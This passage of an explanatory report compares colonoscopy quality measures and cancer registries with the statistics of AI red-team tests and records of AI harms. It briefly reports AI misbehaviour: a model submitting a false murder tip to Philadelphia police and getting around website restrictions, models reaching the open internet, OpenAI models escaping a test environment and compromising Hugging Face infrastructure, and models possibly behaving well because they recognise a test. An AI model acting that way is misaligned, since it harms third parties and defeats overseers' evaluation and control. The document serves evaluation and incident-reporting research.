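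MacKenzie and colleagues tested how much adjustment helps by simulating doctors whose true ability they had set. When each doctor performed 50 colonoscopies, adjustment raised the correlation between ADR and ability only from 0.61 to 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. With 1,000 colonoscopies each, it raised the correlation from 0.89 to 0.95. Adjustment therefore helps most once there is enough data to reduce the effect of luck. The simulation probably overstates the benefit, because the simulated patients' risk depended on the same characteristics that the analysis adjusted for.

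For doctors with few examinations, MacKenzie and colleagues also tried shrinkage, which pulls each doctor's rate towards the group average, and pulls it further when there is less data. Suppose doctors' true rates average 25%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A doctor who finds adenomas in 3 of 30 patients has a raw rate of 10%, but a shrunken estimate of about 17%. With 100 in 1,000 patients, the estimate stays close to 10%. In a simulated year of registry data, shrinkage raised the correlation between doctors' estimated rates and their true ability from 0.77 to 0.88. It makes doctors less likely to be judged poor on a few cases, but it also makes a bad doctor who performs few colonoscopies look closer to average than she is.

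In real data, patient differences explain only part of the variation between doctors. In *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection*, Brand, Crook and colleagues (2017) predicted the ADRs of 66 US doctors from their patients' age, sex, weight, general health, ethnicity and reason for examination. In the half of the data used to build the model, predicted rates ranged from 31% to 40%, while actual rates ranged from 20% to 52.5%. Across both halves, 30 doctors had a 95% interval that excluded their predicted rate, although only about three would be expected by chance. Some of the gap may come from factors the database did not record, such as smoking, but much of it is probably due to skill.

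In a study reported by The Hospitalist, Jensen and his colleagues found that doctors ranked similarly among their peers before and after adjustment. They concluded that adjustment was likely to be needed only where doctors' patients differed greatly in age and sex.

*Differences in colonoscopy performance among four endoscopy centers in Western Norway* (Pedersen, Engjom and colleagues, 2025) used Norway's measure, the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A university clinic scored 24.2% and a private practice 28.2%. But inflammatory bowel disease was the reason for 31% of the clinic's examinations and only 1.3% of the practice's, and doctors find few polyps in these patients. After adjustment for age, sex and reason for examination, the gap disappeared. One local hospital's raw score of 25.9% was better than the university clinic's, but it had the oldest patients,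 and polyps are more common with age. After adjustment, its odds of finding a polyp were 21% lower than the practice's.

Adjustment depends on accurate records. *Colonoscopy Indication Algorithm Performance Across Diverse Health Care Systems* (Burnett-Hartman, Kamineni and colleagues, 2019) compared a program that infers the reason for a colonoscopy from billing and laboratory codes with a manual reading of the notes. In three US health systems, the program recognised about 80% of screening examinations but between 11% and 67% of follow-up examinations. Mistaking follow-up for screening would inflate a doctor's screening adenoma detection rate (ADR).

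Adjusting a score can also hide poor work. Boroff and colleagues suggest that doctors investigating pain or bleeding may leave a tiny growth in place if it does not explain the symptom. If so, part of the lower rate in these examinations comes from doctors' choices, and an analyst who adjusts for the reason for the examination will attribute that part to differences between patients.

### What a perfect score on an AI test shows

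When developers test a well-trained model for harmful answers, they may see none at all. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each prompt, independently of the others. The chance of no harmful answers in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

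p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that passes all 520 could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. If users sent it a million similar requests, it could give as many as 5,700 harmful answers. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

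Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. If a new version halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each version.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit doesn't determine how much more confident a developer should be after a clean result. To work this out, Kaur compares an unsafe model, which has a certain harm rate, with an acceptable one, which has half that rate. The more likely the acceptable model is to produce a clean result, relative to the unsafe one, the stronger the evidence a clean result provides that the developer's model is acceptable.

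The unsafe model, with a harm rate of 1%, would get through 520 prompts without a failure 0.5% of the time. The acceptable model, with a rate of 0.5%, would do so 7.4% of the time, about 14 times as often. Kaur expresses these ratios in bits. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of one possibility, so 3.8 bits multiply them by about 14. A developer who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 93% confident that the model is the acceptable one.

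| Harm rate if unsafe | Chance that the unsafe model passes all 520 | Chance that the acceptable model does | Evidence from a clean result | Confidence that the model is acceptable, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 3.8 bits | 93% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 77% | 0.4 bits | 56% | 1,386 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.004 bits | 50.1% | 138,629 |

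If a harm occurs once in 100,000 prompts, both models would almost certainly pass, so passing is almost no evidence about which one the developer has. The exact figures depend on Kaur's choice to compare a harm rate with half that rate. If the alternative were a model that never failed, the evidence at a harm rate of 0.1% would double to about 0.75 bits, still less than the 1 bit needed to double the odds.

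A failure can be more informative than a clean result. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 0.001%, a single failure in 520 prompts provides almost one bit of evidence that the tested model is the unsafe one, about 270 times as much evidence as a clean result provides that it is the acceptable one. If the rate is 1%, however, a single failure is evidence for the acceptable model, because the unsafe one would be expected to fail about five times.

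### When the prompts are not independent

These calculations treat the prompts as independent trials, which means that once the model's overall harm rate is known, its answer to one prompt doesn't help predict its answer to another. Test designers often break this assumption by writing many variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse ten rewordings of it.

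A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of variations and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

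Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts given to its Claude 2 model had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive individual responses.

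The assumption also fails when an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last answer. A hundred such attempts form one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different expert or with no memory of the first trial. If a model recognises the test and behaves well throughout as a result, all its answers share one cause, so extra prompts add little information. The ADR partly avoids clustering because it counts each patient only once.

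### Why a sharper test can beat a larger one

A test is informative when safe and unsafe models perform differently on it. Suppose a team of experts could get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, because 90% of safe models would withstand the attempt and only 10% of unsafe ones would. That one failed campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list to provide the same amount.

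If the same team also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would provide only 0.6 bits of evidence, and if it succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would provide none. These are Kaur's illustrative figures, not measurements of real teams. They show why a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a test useful.

To measure how well a test distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones, a developer needs to try it on a known example of each. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models known to be unsafe, but almost none report how often their tests detect them. A model known to be acceptable is harder to obtain, because someone must first establish by other means that it is.

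### When test prompts differ from real use

Case mix also affects AI tests. Developers can give every model the same prompts, which avoids the unfairness of comparing doctors who see different patients. But if the mix of prompts differs from the mix of real requests, the score may be a poor guide to how often a model fails in use. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of blatant requests for harmful help and 5% of disguised ones. Its failure rate is about 0.6% on a test in which 90% of requests are blatant, but about 2.6% in use if real harmful requests are evenly divided between the two kinds. A larger test with the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.6% rate.

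Yu and colleagues weight each category by its share of real requests, which is the equivalent of case-mix adjustment. This requires knowing what people ask, and it cannot correct for a kind of request that is missing from the test.

Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most chatbot users are not attacking it. The benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

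## Building records of the harms themselves

When Corley and colleagues studied colonoscopy, they could use cancer diagnoses going back to 1998, four years before anyone proposed the adenoma detection rate (ADR), because California's registries were already collecting them. For most of the late harms that AI might cause, someone would have to start such a record.

### What the cancer registries supplied

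To connect cancers with the doctors who might have prevented them, the Kaiser researchers needed five things:

1. Near-complete capture. Hospitals and laboratories report cancers routinely, so a case enters the registry whether or not anyone suspects that a colonoscopy missed something.
2. An agreed case definition. Besides the pathologists' shared definition of bowel cancer, the researchers had a fixed rule for which cases counted as interval cancers.
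3. A date for each diagnosis.
4. A denominator, meaning the number of people who could have developed cancer and how long the researchers followed them.
5. An identifier that links each patient with cancer to the earlier colonoscopy and the doctor who performed it.

The records contained 8,730 bowel cancers. Of these, 8,018 were found within six months of a colonoscopy and so counted as detected, and the other 712 were interval cancers. Without dates, the doctors' failures would have been mixed up with their successes, which were about eleven times as common.

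The 223,842 patients in the analysis were followed for a total of 927,523 person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year. Dividing the count of 712 interval cancers by this denominator gives a rate of 7.7 per 10,000 person-years. The researchers stopped counting a patient's time when she left Kaiser, because someone who moved away and developed cancer elsewhere would otherwise have been counted as cancer-free.

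The five things came from Kaiser's electronic records and the registries together. Kaiser both insures and treats its members, so its records covered the examination, the laboratory result and how long each patient stayed. The registries added the later diagnosis.

### How the definition changes the count

Corley and colleagues counted interval cancers for up to ten years after the colonoscopy, but the Polish screening programme that supplied the first evidence for the ADR counted only those diagnosed before the patient's next scheduled examination. Suppose a doctor removes several adenomas from a patient and tells her to return in three years. If she misses that appointment and is diagnosed with cancer four years after the colonoscopy, her cancer counts under Corley's definition but not under the Polish one.

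The Polish programme recorded 42 interval cancers in 188,788 person-years, or 2.2 per 10,000. That is less than a third of the Kaiser rate, partly because the patients differed. All the Polish patients had come for screening, whereas more than four-fifths of the Kaiser examinations were for symptoms, abnormal tests or follow-up. Among Kaiser's screening patients the rate was 5.0 per 10,000. The rest of the gap could come from the different windows, the shorter Polish follow-up, the underlying risk in each country or how often doctors missed cancers, and the rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

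A definition also needs a rule for assigning each case to a particular doctor or version of an AI system. When a patient had had several colonoscopies, the Kaiser researchers assigned her cancer to the doctor who performed the last one, even though an earlier doctor might have missed the same growth. This is somewhat arbitrary, but the last doctor had the final chance to find it. The same rule would work badly for lost skill. If a pupil used four versions of a chatbot over three years, assigning her poor exam result to the fourth would ignore most of her exposure, so a record of skill loss would have to add up her use across versions.

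### Voluntary incident databases

The best-known public record of AI harms is the AI Incident Database, where people submit reports of things that have gone wrong. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) report that it held more than 2,000 reports by 2024. They note that it covers only tangible harms from AI systems already in use, and leaves out near misses and known weaknesses that have not yet caused harm.

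Such a database is useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they occur, because a case appears only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and reports it. The database also doesn't record how many people use the systems. If reports about chatbots double in a year when chatbot use doubles, the risk to each user may not have changed.

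Kolt and colleagues propose that developers regularly give governments usage statistics and descriptions of incidents, including near misses. These reports would provide a rough denominator for incident rates, but they would not show whether the people who were harmed had used the system more than others. Researchers need to know this when a harm also happens without AI.

### Developers' usage logs

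Developers' own logs are much better records of exposure, since they can show which account used which model version, when, and for what. They can also be searched at very large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic looked for tests in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake. Anthropic found four cases, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

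That search worked because the harmful act was in the transcripts. A pupil's exam result two years later would not appear there, and one company's log would not show what she did with a rival's chatbot or on her brother's account.

Outsiders can rarely link a developer's published cases to other records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's models submitting forms and getting around restrictions on real websites, but does not name the organisations affected. Anthropic withheld the names to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and because the organisations asked it to. These are good reasons, but a researcher cannot match an unnamed case to records of what happened next. Cancer registries handle the same conflict by keeping identities confidential while allowing approved researchers to link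 records.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

One case in that report shows how long even a single, plainly worded message can go unnoticed. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

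Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police only then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

The police had the tip in their records from the first night, but they had no reason to think an AI model had written it. Anthropic could eventually trace it, but only by examining what its model had done. The harm was small, since no detective ever read the tip. A slow decline in pupils' algebra would be harder to trace, because the tip was a single event with an exact time and a written text.

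### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for large AI developers. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also describes California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

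The European Union's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The other duty, in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery.

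| Law | Applies from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
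| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2026 on paper, later in practice | Report serious incidents within 15 days, a death within 10, and widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 |

Article 73, in the last row, had a separate starting date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the EU's main rules for those systems apply. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed those rules, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as exam scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

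One provision in Article 73 would help anyone studying causes later. After a serious incident, the company must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the cause until it has informed the authorities. This duty to preserve the version involved is valuable for products that change every few months.

Even some sudden incidents may fall outside these laws. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required this incident to be reported but may not require it for future ones. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

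### Why these laws miss gradual harms

Article 73's 15-day deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine days after it discovered the tip, which would have met a 15-day deadline of this kind, although the event was by then 81 days old. When a harm builds up slowly across many people, the company may never become aware of it at any particular moment, so the deadline may never start.

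Article 73 also requires a causal link between the system and the incident, or at least a reasonable likelihood of one. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pupils would fail an exam without AI, and that a chatbot raises the number to 143. It has caused 43 extra failures, but nobody can say which ones. The chance that the chatbot caused any given failure is 43 in 143, or 30%. A company that investigated the failures one at a time could reasonably conclude that each probably had some other cause, and report none of them.

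The legal definitions exclude most gradual harms. The EU's list of serious incidents covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but not a lower exam mark. Under California's statute, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that explains homework would probably not count as high-risk in the EU unless it also assessed the pupil.

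Flaws in AI-written software are a partial exception. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports could become a fairly good record of the harm, even for flaws that have been in the code for years. But to connect a flaw with AI, the maker would need to know whether a model wrote that part of the code, and which model. Programmers would have to start recording this now, when they add the code.

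Compared with a cancer registry, each of the existing AI records lacks something essential.

| Requirement | Cancer registry linked to Kaiser's records | Voluntary incident database | Developer's usage logs | Legally required reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete capture | Yes | No | Of use, but not of later harm | Only of incidents the company notices |
| Agreed case definition | Yes | Loose | None for late harms | Yes, for sudden and severe events |
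| Date | Yes | Usually | Of use | Yes |
| Denominator | Yes | No | Yes, for one company's users | No |
| Link to earlier exposure | Yes | Rarely | Has the exposure but no outcome to link it to | To the system, but rarely to a person's history of use |

Most of the work in building a record for AI is therefore joining the usage logs to outcome records that other organisations hold.

### A record of lost skill

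School mathematics would be a good place to begin, because public exams already do much of what a cancer registry does. Nearly every pupil takes them on a known date and without AI, and examiners use a common marking scheme.

Researchers should enrol every pupil who enters secondary school in a region in a given year. Families who volunteer for a study of AI may well use it differently from other families, so a sample of volunteers could be unrepresentative, though it would be easier to recruit. Each pupil would take a short unaided test on entry. Many will already have used chatbots, so the test would not measure their ability before any exposure to AI, but it would be far better than trying to work out five years later how able they were on entry. If a pupil moves away, the researchers would count her follow-up time only until she leaves, as was done for patients who left Kaiser.

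The developer of the school's AI tutor would supply a weekly summary of each pupil's exposure, giving the minutes of use, the model version and how often the tutor gave a full solution instead of a hint. The conversations can stay with the developer. The main weakness is that the school's tutor does not log pupils' use of AI on private accounts. A yearly questionnaire would catch some of this use, and account histories from a sample of pupils who agree to share them would show how much the questionnaire misses.

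Choosing a comparison group is harder, because few pupils will avoid AI altogether, and those who do are likely to be unusual in other ways. Comparing different kinds of use makes more sense. The region could randomly assign schools either a tutor that gives hints or one that gives full solutions, or it could randomize the order in which schools receive a tutor. Without random assignment, researchers would have to compare heavy users with light ones and adjust for scores on the entry test, and they could not be sure that the adjustment was enough.

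The case definition should be fixed before anyone sees the results. A case might be a pupil whose unaided exam mark at age 14 or 16 is at least ten points below what the entry test predicts. Some pupils will meet that definition for reasons unrelated to AI, such as illness or a bad teacher. This is not a problem as long as such reasons are equally common in the groups being compared.

Neither the developer nor the schools should hold the linked data, since the results will reflect on both. A national statistics office could hold it instead. The developer and the exam authority would each send their records under the pupil's official number. The office would match them, replace the number with a random code and let approved researchers use the data only on its own computers. This would keep pupils' marks from the developer and their chatbot use from their teachers. The law or the purchasing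 contract would have to require the developer to continue supplying data after unwelcome results, and to keep the old logs when it retires a model.

The review board for the Kaiser study waived individual consent, which is one reason the study's coverage was so good. But many parents would reasonably want a say in whether their children's chatbot use is recorded. Telling families about the record and letting them opt out would keep most pupils in, although the comparison would be less reliable if heavy users opted out more often than others.

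Every part of such a record already exists for doctors who use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The software can log when it is on, the clinic records who performed each colonoscopy, and the registry records the cancers. The obstacle is the number of patients the record would need to include.

### How many people the record needs

Researchers usually compare late harms in two groups with a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other over the same follow-up. A ratio of 0.7 means that one group has the event at 70% of the other's rate. If the groups are equal in size, the number of events needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given ratio, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

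events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a hazard ratio of 0.7, ln HR is −0.357, and its square is 0.127. The top of the fraction is about 31.4, so the study needs 247 events. At the Kaiser rate of 7.7 per 10,000 person-years, observing that many cancers takes about 320,000 person-years.

| Hazard ratio to detect | Events needed | Person-years at the Kaiser cancer rate |
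|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 86,000 |
| 0.7 | 247 | 320,000 |
| 0.8 | 631 | 820,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,829 | 3.7 million |

A hospital that performs 2,000 colonoscopies a year and follows each patient for five years gets 10,000 person-years of follow-up from each year's patients. It would need 32 years' worth of patients to detect a ratio of 0.7. A study of whether AI-related skill loss leads to cancer therefore has to pool data from many hospitals, and if the effect is small, it may need data from a whole country.

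Poor exam results are much more common than cancer, so the school record is more practical. The formula requires the same number of events, 247, to detect a harm that raises the rate by 43% as a benefit that lowers it by 30%, because 1.43 is 1 ÷ 0.7. If 5% of pupils met the case definition each year, 247 events would require about 4,900 person-years, or roughly 2,500 pupils followed for two years.

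Using the marks themselves requires fewer pupils still, because a mark contains more information than whether a pupil reached a threshold. To detect a small average difference, a tenth of a standard deviation, a study needs about 1,570 pupils in each group. This assumes that the study assigns each pupil a tutor at random. If it assigns whole schools to one tutor or the other, it needs the same correction as for families of similar test prompts, because pupils in the same school resemble one another. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.1 between marks within a school, the total rises from about 3,100 pupils to 34,000, in some 340 schools. Adjusting for the entry test would reduce that considerably, since much of the resemblance comes from differences that existed when the pupils arrived.

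The groups may also be very unequal in size. If only one pupil in ten is a light user, detecting the same hazard ratio takes 686 events instead of 247. Waiting makes this worse, because light users become scarcer as AI use spreads.

Missing exposure data causes a similar problem. Suppose that heavy use raises the rate of poor results by 43%, but a fifth of the pupils recorded as light users are actually heavy users on private accounts. The difference between the recorded groups shrinks to about 32%, and detecting it takes 417 events. Enrolling more pupils would make it easier to detect a difference, but the estimate would still be too low. To correct it, the researchers would need to know how many pupils were recorded in the wrong group, which is why they would ask a sample of pupils to share their private account histories.

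## Checking the measure against recorded harms

Researchers can use an outcome record to test whether a proxy measure predicts the harm it stands for. The first such test of the adenoma detection rate (ADR) appeared in 2010, eight years after the US task force proposed the measure. Studies in the United States, Europe and Taiwan have since covered well over a million examinations, and in each study the patients of doctors or hospitals with higher rates had fewer cancers afterwards. Because these studies compare different doctors, they don't show whether a doctor who raises her own rate lowers her patients' risk of cancer.

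AI researchers have begun to make similar checks. In one experiment on political persuasion, eight weeks of everyday chatbot use changed opinions roughly a tenth as much as a single conversation arranged as a test.

### How a registry check works

At Kaiser Permanente, Corley and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. Fix each doctor's score. They calculated the ADR from screening examinations, and left out doctors with fewer than 300 colonoscopies or fewer than 75 screening examinations.
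2. Link every patient to the cancer registries.
3. Follow each patient until she developed bowel cancer, left Kaiser, completed ten years or reached the end of 2010.
4. Adjust for differences between the doctors' patients in age, sex, other illnesses and reason for the examination.
5. Look for a graded relation, in which the cancer rate falls steadily as the ADR rises.

The researchers used a doctor's adenoma detection rate in screening to predict cancers among all the doctor's patients, including those who came because of symptoms. This is reasonable only if doctors who find more adenomas in screening also find more in other examinations. That was largely true at Kaiser, where the correlation between doctors' rates in screening and in examinations for symptoms or abnormal tests was 0.75.

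For the adjustment they used a method called Cox regression. Each time a patient develops cancer, the method compares her with all the patients still under observation after the same length of time. The model assumes that

cancer rate = baseline rate × exp(b × ADR + terms for age, sex and so on)

and the analysis finds the value of b that best fits the data. In the Kaiser data exp(b) was 0.97, so each extra percentage point of ADR went with a 3% lower cancer rate. These reductions compound. Ten extra points multiply the rate by 0.97 ten times over, which gives 0.74, or a 26% reduction.

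### The first check, in Poland

The first evidence came from a Polish screening programme that measured the adenoma detection rates (ADRs) of 186 doctors, who examined 45,026 people. Only 42 of those people developed interval cancers. The rate of these cancers was more than ten times as high among patients whose doctors had an ADR below 20% as among patients whose doctors had an ADR of at least 20%.

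That ratio is very imprecise. For doctors with an ADR below 11%, the estimate was 10.9, but the data were compatible with anything from 1.4 to 87. Intervals that wide suggest that the patients of doctors with an ADR of at least 20% had only one or two cancers between them. Corley and colleagues note that only 14% of the Polish doctors reached that rate, compared with more than 80% of the doctors in their own study.

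The ratio also showed no graded relation below 20%. It was 10.9 for doctors under 11%, 10.8 for those between 11% and 15%, and 12.5 for those between 15% and 20%. With 42 cancers, the researchers could not distinguish a real step at 20% from a gradual slope hidden by chance, so these figures do not establish that a doctor at 19% was no safer than one at 9%.

The Polish researchers also tested whether later cancer was linked to how often doctors reach the far end of the bowel, another measure that specialist societies recommended. They found no significant link. Again, 42 cancers are too few to rule one out, but after this study the ADR had supporting evidence that the other measure lacked.

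### The graded relation at Kaiser

Corley and colleagues had enough interval cancers (712) to divide their 136 doctors into five groups and estimate a cancer rate for each. The adjusted hazard ratios in the table compare each group with the lowest-scoring one.

| Doctors' ADR | Interval cancers | Cancers per 10,000 person-years | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4–19.0% | 186 | 9.8 | 1 |
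| 19.1–23.9% | 144 | 8.6 | 0.93 (0.70–1.23) |
| 23.9–28.4% | 139 | 8.0 | 0.85 (0.68–1.06) |
| 28.4–33.5% | 167 | 7.0 | 0.70 (0.54–0.91) |
| 33.5–52.5% | 76 | 4.8 | 0.52 (0.39–0.69) |

The cancer rate among patients falls with each higher-scoring group of doctors. The intervals for neighbouring groups overlap a good deal, so the evidence comes from the overall trend rather than any one comparison. Even patients of doctors with respectable scores had more cancers than patients of the top group, which a few incompetent doctors would not explain.

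The estimate of 3% per point agrees with the table. The median ADR was 16.6% in the bottom group and 38.9% in the top group. Over that difference of 22.3 points, a 3% reduction per point gives a hazard ratio of 0.97^22.3, or 0.51. The gap was wider for more serious outcomes. The hazard ratio for the top group compared with the bottom group was 0.43 for cancers that had already spread and 0.38 for fatal ones, though only 147 patients died.

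### One cancer for every 213 colonoscopies

To estimate how many cancers are at stake, a clinic needs the hazard ratio, the bottom group's cancer rate and the length of time. Using these inputs, Corley and colleagues estimated that a doctor who moved from the bottom group to the top one might prevent one cancer over the next ten years for every 213 colonoscopies.

Ten-year risk in the bottom group = 9.8 ÷ 10,000 × 10 = 0.98%

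Risk removed by moving to the top group = 0.98% × (1 − 0.52) = 0.47%

Colonoscopies per cancer prevented = 1 ÷ 0.0047 = 213

At the central estimate, 4.7 cancers would be prevented per 1,000 colonoscopies. The ends of the interval for the hazard ratio, 0.39 and 0.69, give a range of about 170 to 330 colonoscopies per cancer prevented. In the European trial that invited people to a single colonoscopy, the invited group had 3.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 people after 13 years. The populations differ, and many of the people invited in that trial never came, but the choice of doctor may matter about as much as being invited.

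The ten-year figure is partly an extrapolation. Half the examinations had less than three years of follow-up, so the calculation assumes that later years resemble earlier ones. The gap between doctors seemed to narrow with time. The hazard ratio was 0.40 for cancers found within three years and 0.61 for those found later, although the confidence intervals overlap. If the gap does narrow, it would take more than 213 colonoscopies to prevent one cancer. The larger assumption is that the ADR itself accounts for the difference between the groups.

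### Later studies

*Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer* (Schottinger, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the check with newer examinations at three Kaiser organisations. It improved on the earlier design by taking each doctor's score from the calendar year before the patient's examination. In the original study, the score of a doctor who examined a patient in 1999 was based partly on work done years later.

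Two European groups studied people who had a colonoscopy because a stool test had found traces of blood. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk for Interval Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer* (Wisse, Erler and colleagues, 2022) used data from the Dutch national programme, and *Adenoma Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk in Fecal Immunochemical Test Screening* (2023) covered north-eastern Italy.

| Setting | Later cancers | Typical ADR | Fall in cancer rate per extra point of ADR |
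|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, 1998–2010 | 712 | 26% | 3% |
| Kaiser, 2011–2017 | 619 | 28% | 3% |
| Netherlands, after a positive stool test | 209 | 67% | 5% |
| North-eastern Italy, after a positive stool test | 277 | 48% | 4% |

The agreement is impressive, although the two Kaiser studies aren't fully independent because both include Kaiser's Northern California clinics and probably some of the same doctors.

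What a score means, however, depends on the patients. An ADR of 55% would have been the highest in the first Kaiser study, but it was poor in the Dutch programme. Wisse and colleagues expected more than 4.5 interval cancers within five years among 1,000 patients of a doctor at 55%, compared with about 2 for a doctor at 70%. Sleiman and Schoenfeld report in *High Adenoma Detection Rate Decreases Post-Colonoscopy CRC in FIT-Based Screening Program* that all the Dutch doctors met their programme's minimum of 30%.

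It is less clear whether the benefit continues at the top of the range. In Italy, the cancer rate fell from 13.1 to 6.0 per 10,000 person-years over the first four groups of doctors, and then only to 5.8 in the highest. In the later Kaiser data, patients of doctors with detection rates between 35% and 40% had the lowest risk. Lee, one of the study's researchers, points out in *Time to Increase Adenoma Detection Rate Benchmarks for Screening Colonoscopies* that too few doctors scored above 40% to tell whether higher rates help further.

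*Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* (Hsu, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2025) used the ADR of each hospital in Taiwan because scores for individual doctors were unavailable. Patients at hospitals with ADRs of 65% or more developed interval cancers at about a quarter of the rate of patients at hospitals below 40%. The difference is larger than in the other studies, but hospitals also differ in staff and equipment, and the analysis adjusted only for age and sex.

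Surprisingly, among Taiwanese patients who developed an interval cancer, 69% of those from high-scoring hospitals survived five years, compared with 82% of those from low-scoring ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest that good examinations remove most slow-growing lesions, and that the remaining cancers tend to be aggressive. If so, there is a limit to what better detection can prevent.

### Seventeen years of follow-up in Britain

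A British trial of flexible sigmoidoscopy, a shorter examination that covers only the last part of the bowel, has the longest follow-up. Researchers randomly invited a third of the participants to have the examination, and at each of the 13 centres a single doctor performed nearly all of them. Cross, Robbins and colleagues (2022), in *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening Associated With Lower Long-Term Colorectal Cancer*, grouped the centres by that doctor's ADR and compared the people screened in each group with uninvited controls from the same group.

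| | High detectors | Intermediate | Low detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ADR | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Cancer in the last part of the bowel, relative to controls | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| The same, in years 6–10 only | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| The same, in years 11–16 only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
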